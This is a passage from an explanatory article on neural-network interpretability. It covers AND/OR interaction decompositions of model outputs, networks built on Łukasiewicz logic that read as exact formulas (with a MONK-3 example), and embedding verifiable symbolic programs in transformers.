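They took a sentence, selected ten of its words or phrases, and recorded a language model's confidence in the next word for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible words or phrases. They then described the results as a sum of two kinds of effect. An AND interaction contributes a fixed amount if all the words in some set are visible, and an OR interaction does so if at least one of them is visible.

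For example, an AND interaction between "never" and "arrived" in a customer's message might add 1.2 to a model's score for approving a refund, and hiding "never" would remove that 1.2. An OR interaction between "lawyer" and "court" might add 0.8, which would remain if "lawyer" were hidden, as long as "court" was still visible.

Ten words have about 2,000 possible interactions, which is more than the number of recorded outputs, so some combination of interactions can always reproduce the outputs exactly. Surprisingly few were needed. Across image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for three-dimensional shapes, the average number of interactions with a noticeable effect ranged from 10 to 79. The 100 largest reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the outputs.

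Each set of interactions describes only altered versions of a single input, which is much less than a specification of the model, and the next sentence needs a new set. The number of queries also grows quickly with sentence length, and a 20-word sentence would require more than a million.

Some patterns do recur. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 interactions between nine parts of the face included 83% of the noticeable interactions in an average photograph. A similar list for motorbikes in the network for three-dimensional shapes included 69%. But each test covered only one category and used parts that people had labeled, and a reader who knows that an interaction will appear still doesn't know how large its effect will be.

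Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their description is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Their results suggest that one decision can often be explained briefly, but don't show that a short set of rules can describe all of a model's decisions. A list of 79 numerical effects is already longer than most people would want to read.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

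A network can also be built so that its weights correspond exactly to a formula. Leandro does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true and have values between 0 and 1. For two statements x and y, the logic defines

- "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1)
- "x or y" as min(1, x + y)
- "not x" as 1 − x.

A neuron can compute these directly. Suppose it adds its two inputs and a constant called the bias, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The neuron computes "and" if the bias is −1 and "or" if it is 0.

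Two such neurons are enough for the refund agent if the inputs include `late`, `standard` and the ready-made property `flatmate`. The first combines `late` and `standard` with "and". The second combines that result with `flatmate` using "or", and outputs 1 exactly when the agent refuses. Someone who knew the weights could read both rules from them without examining any of the agent's decisions.

Training is difficult because the method needs each weight to be −1, 0 or 1, while ordinary training produces weights like 0.73. Leandro compared three ways of pushing the weights toward whole numbers on six small, standard data sets. One reached whole numbers every time and had the best overall accuracy, but none was best on every data set. Even whole-number weights don't guarantee an exact description, because some combinations of weights and bias match neither "and" nor "or". The method then substitutes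 the closest formula it can find, so the description is again an approximation.

On one data set, MONK-3, the network became a formula that can be read exactly. The task is to classify imaginary robots by features such as body shape and jacket color. The formula is "not (body shape or jacket color)", which apparently means that a robot belongs to the class if its body isn't octagonal and its jacket isn't blue. The formula classifies 97.2% of robots correctly.

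The benchmark's definition also includes robots that wear a green jacket and hold a sword. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 (2.8%) belong to the class for that reason alone, which is exactly the share that the formula gets wrong. The formula describes the network perfectly, but the network did not learn the rarer of the definition's two rules. Making a network readable can therefore reduce its accuracy even when the formula is faithful to it, and a reader who treated the formula as the true definition would wrongly exclude those 12 robots.

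These networks are tiny, and nobody could turn a large language model into one by rounding its weights. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a more limited approach, making a short symbolic program part of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A solver can then check the program's behavior on a restricted set of inputs. The proof applies to the altered model, but it doesn't show that the original network followed the same program, and it doesn't cover the whole language model.

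The study also describes a way to test a program without altering the network, using small tasks such as keeping track of quotation marks in code. The researchers first fit a small network to the part of the model that does the task, then look for a short program that matches it. Agreement on the examples used to find the program did not establish that the two were equivalent. In one case, the model produced a single quotation mark where the program produced a double one.
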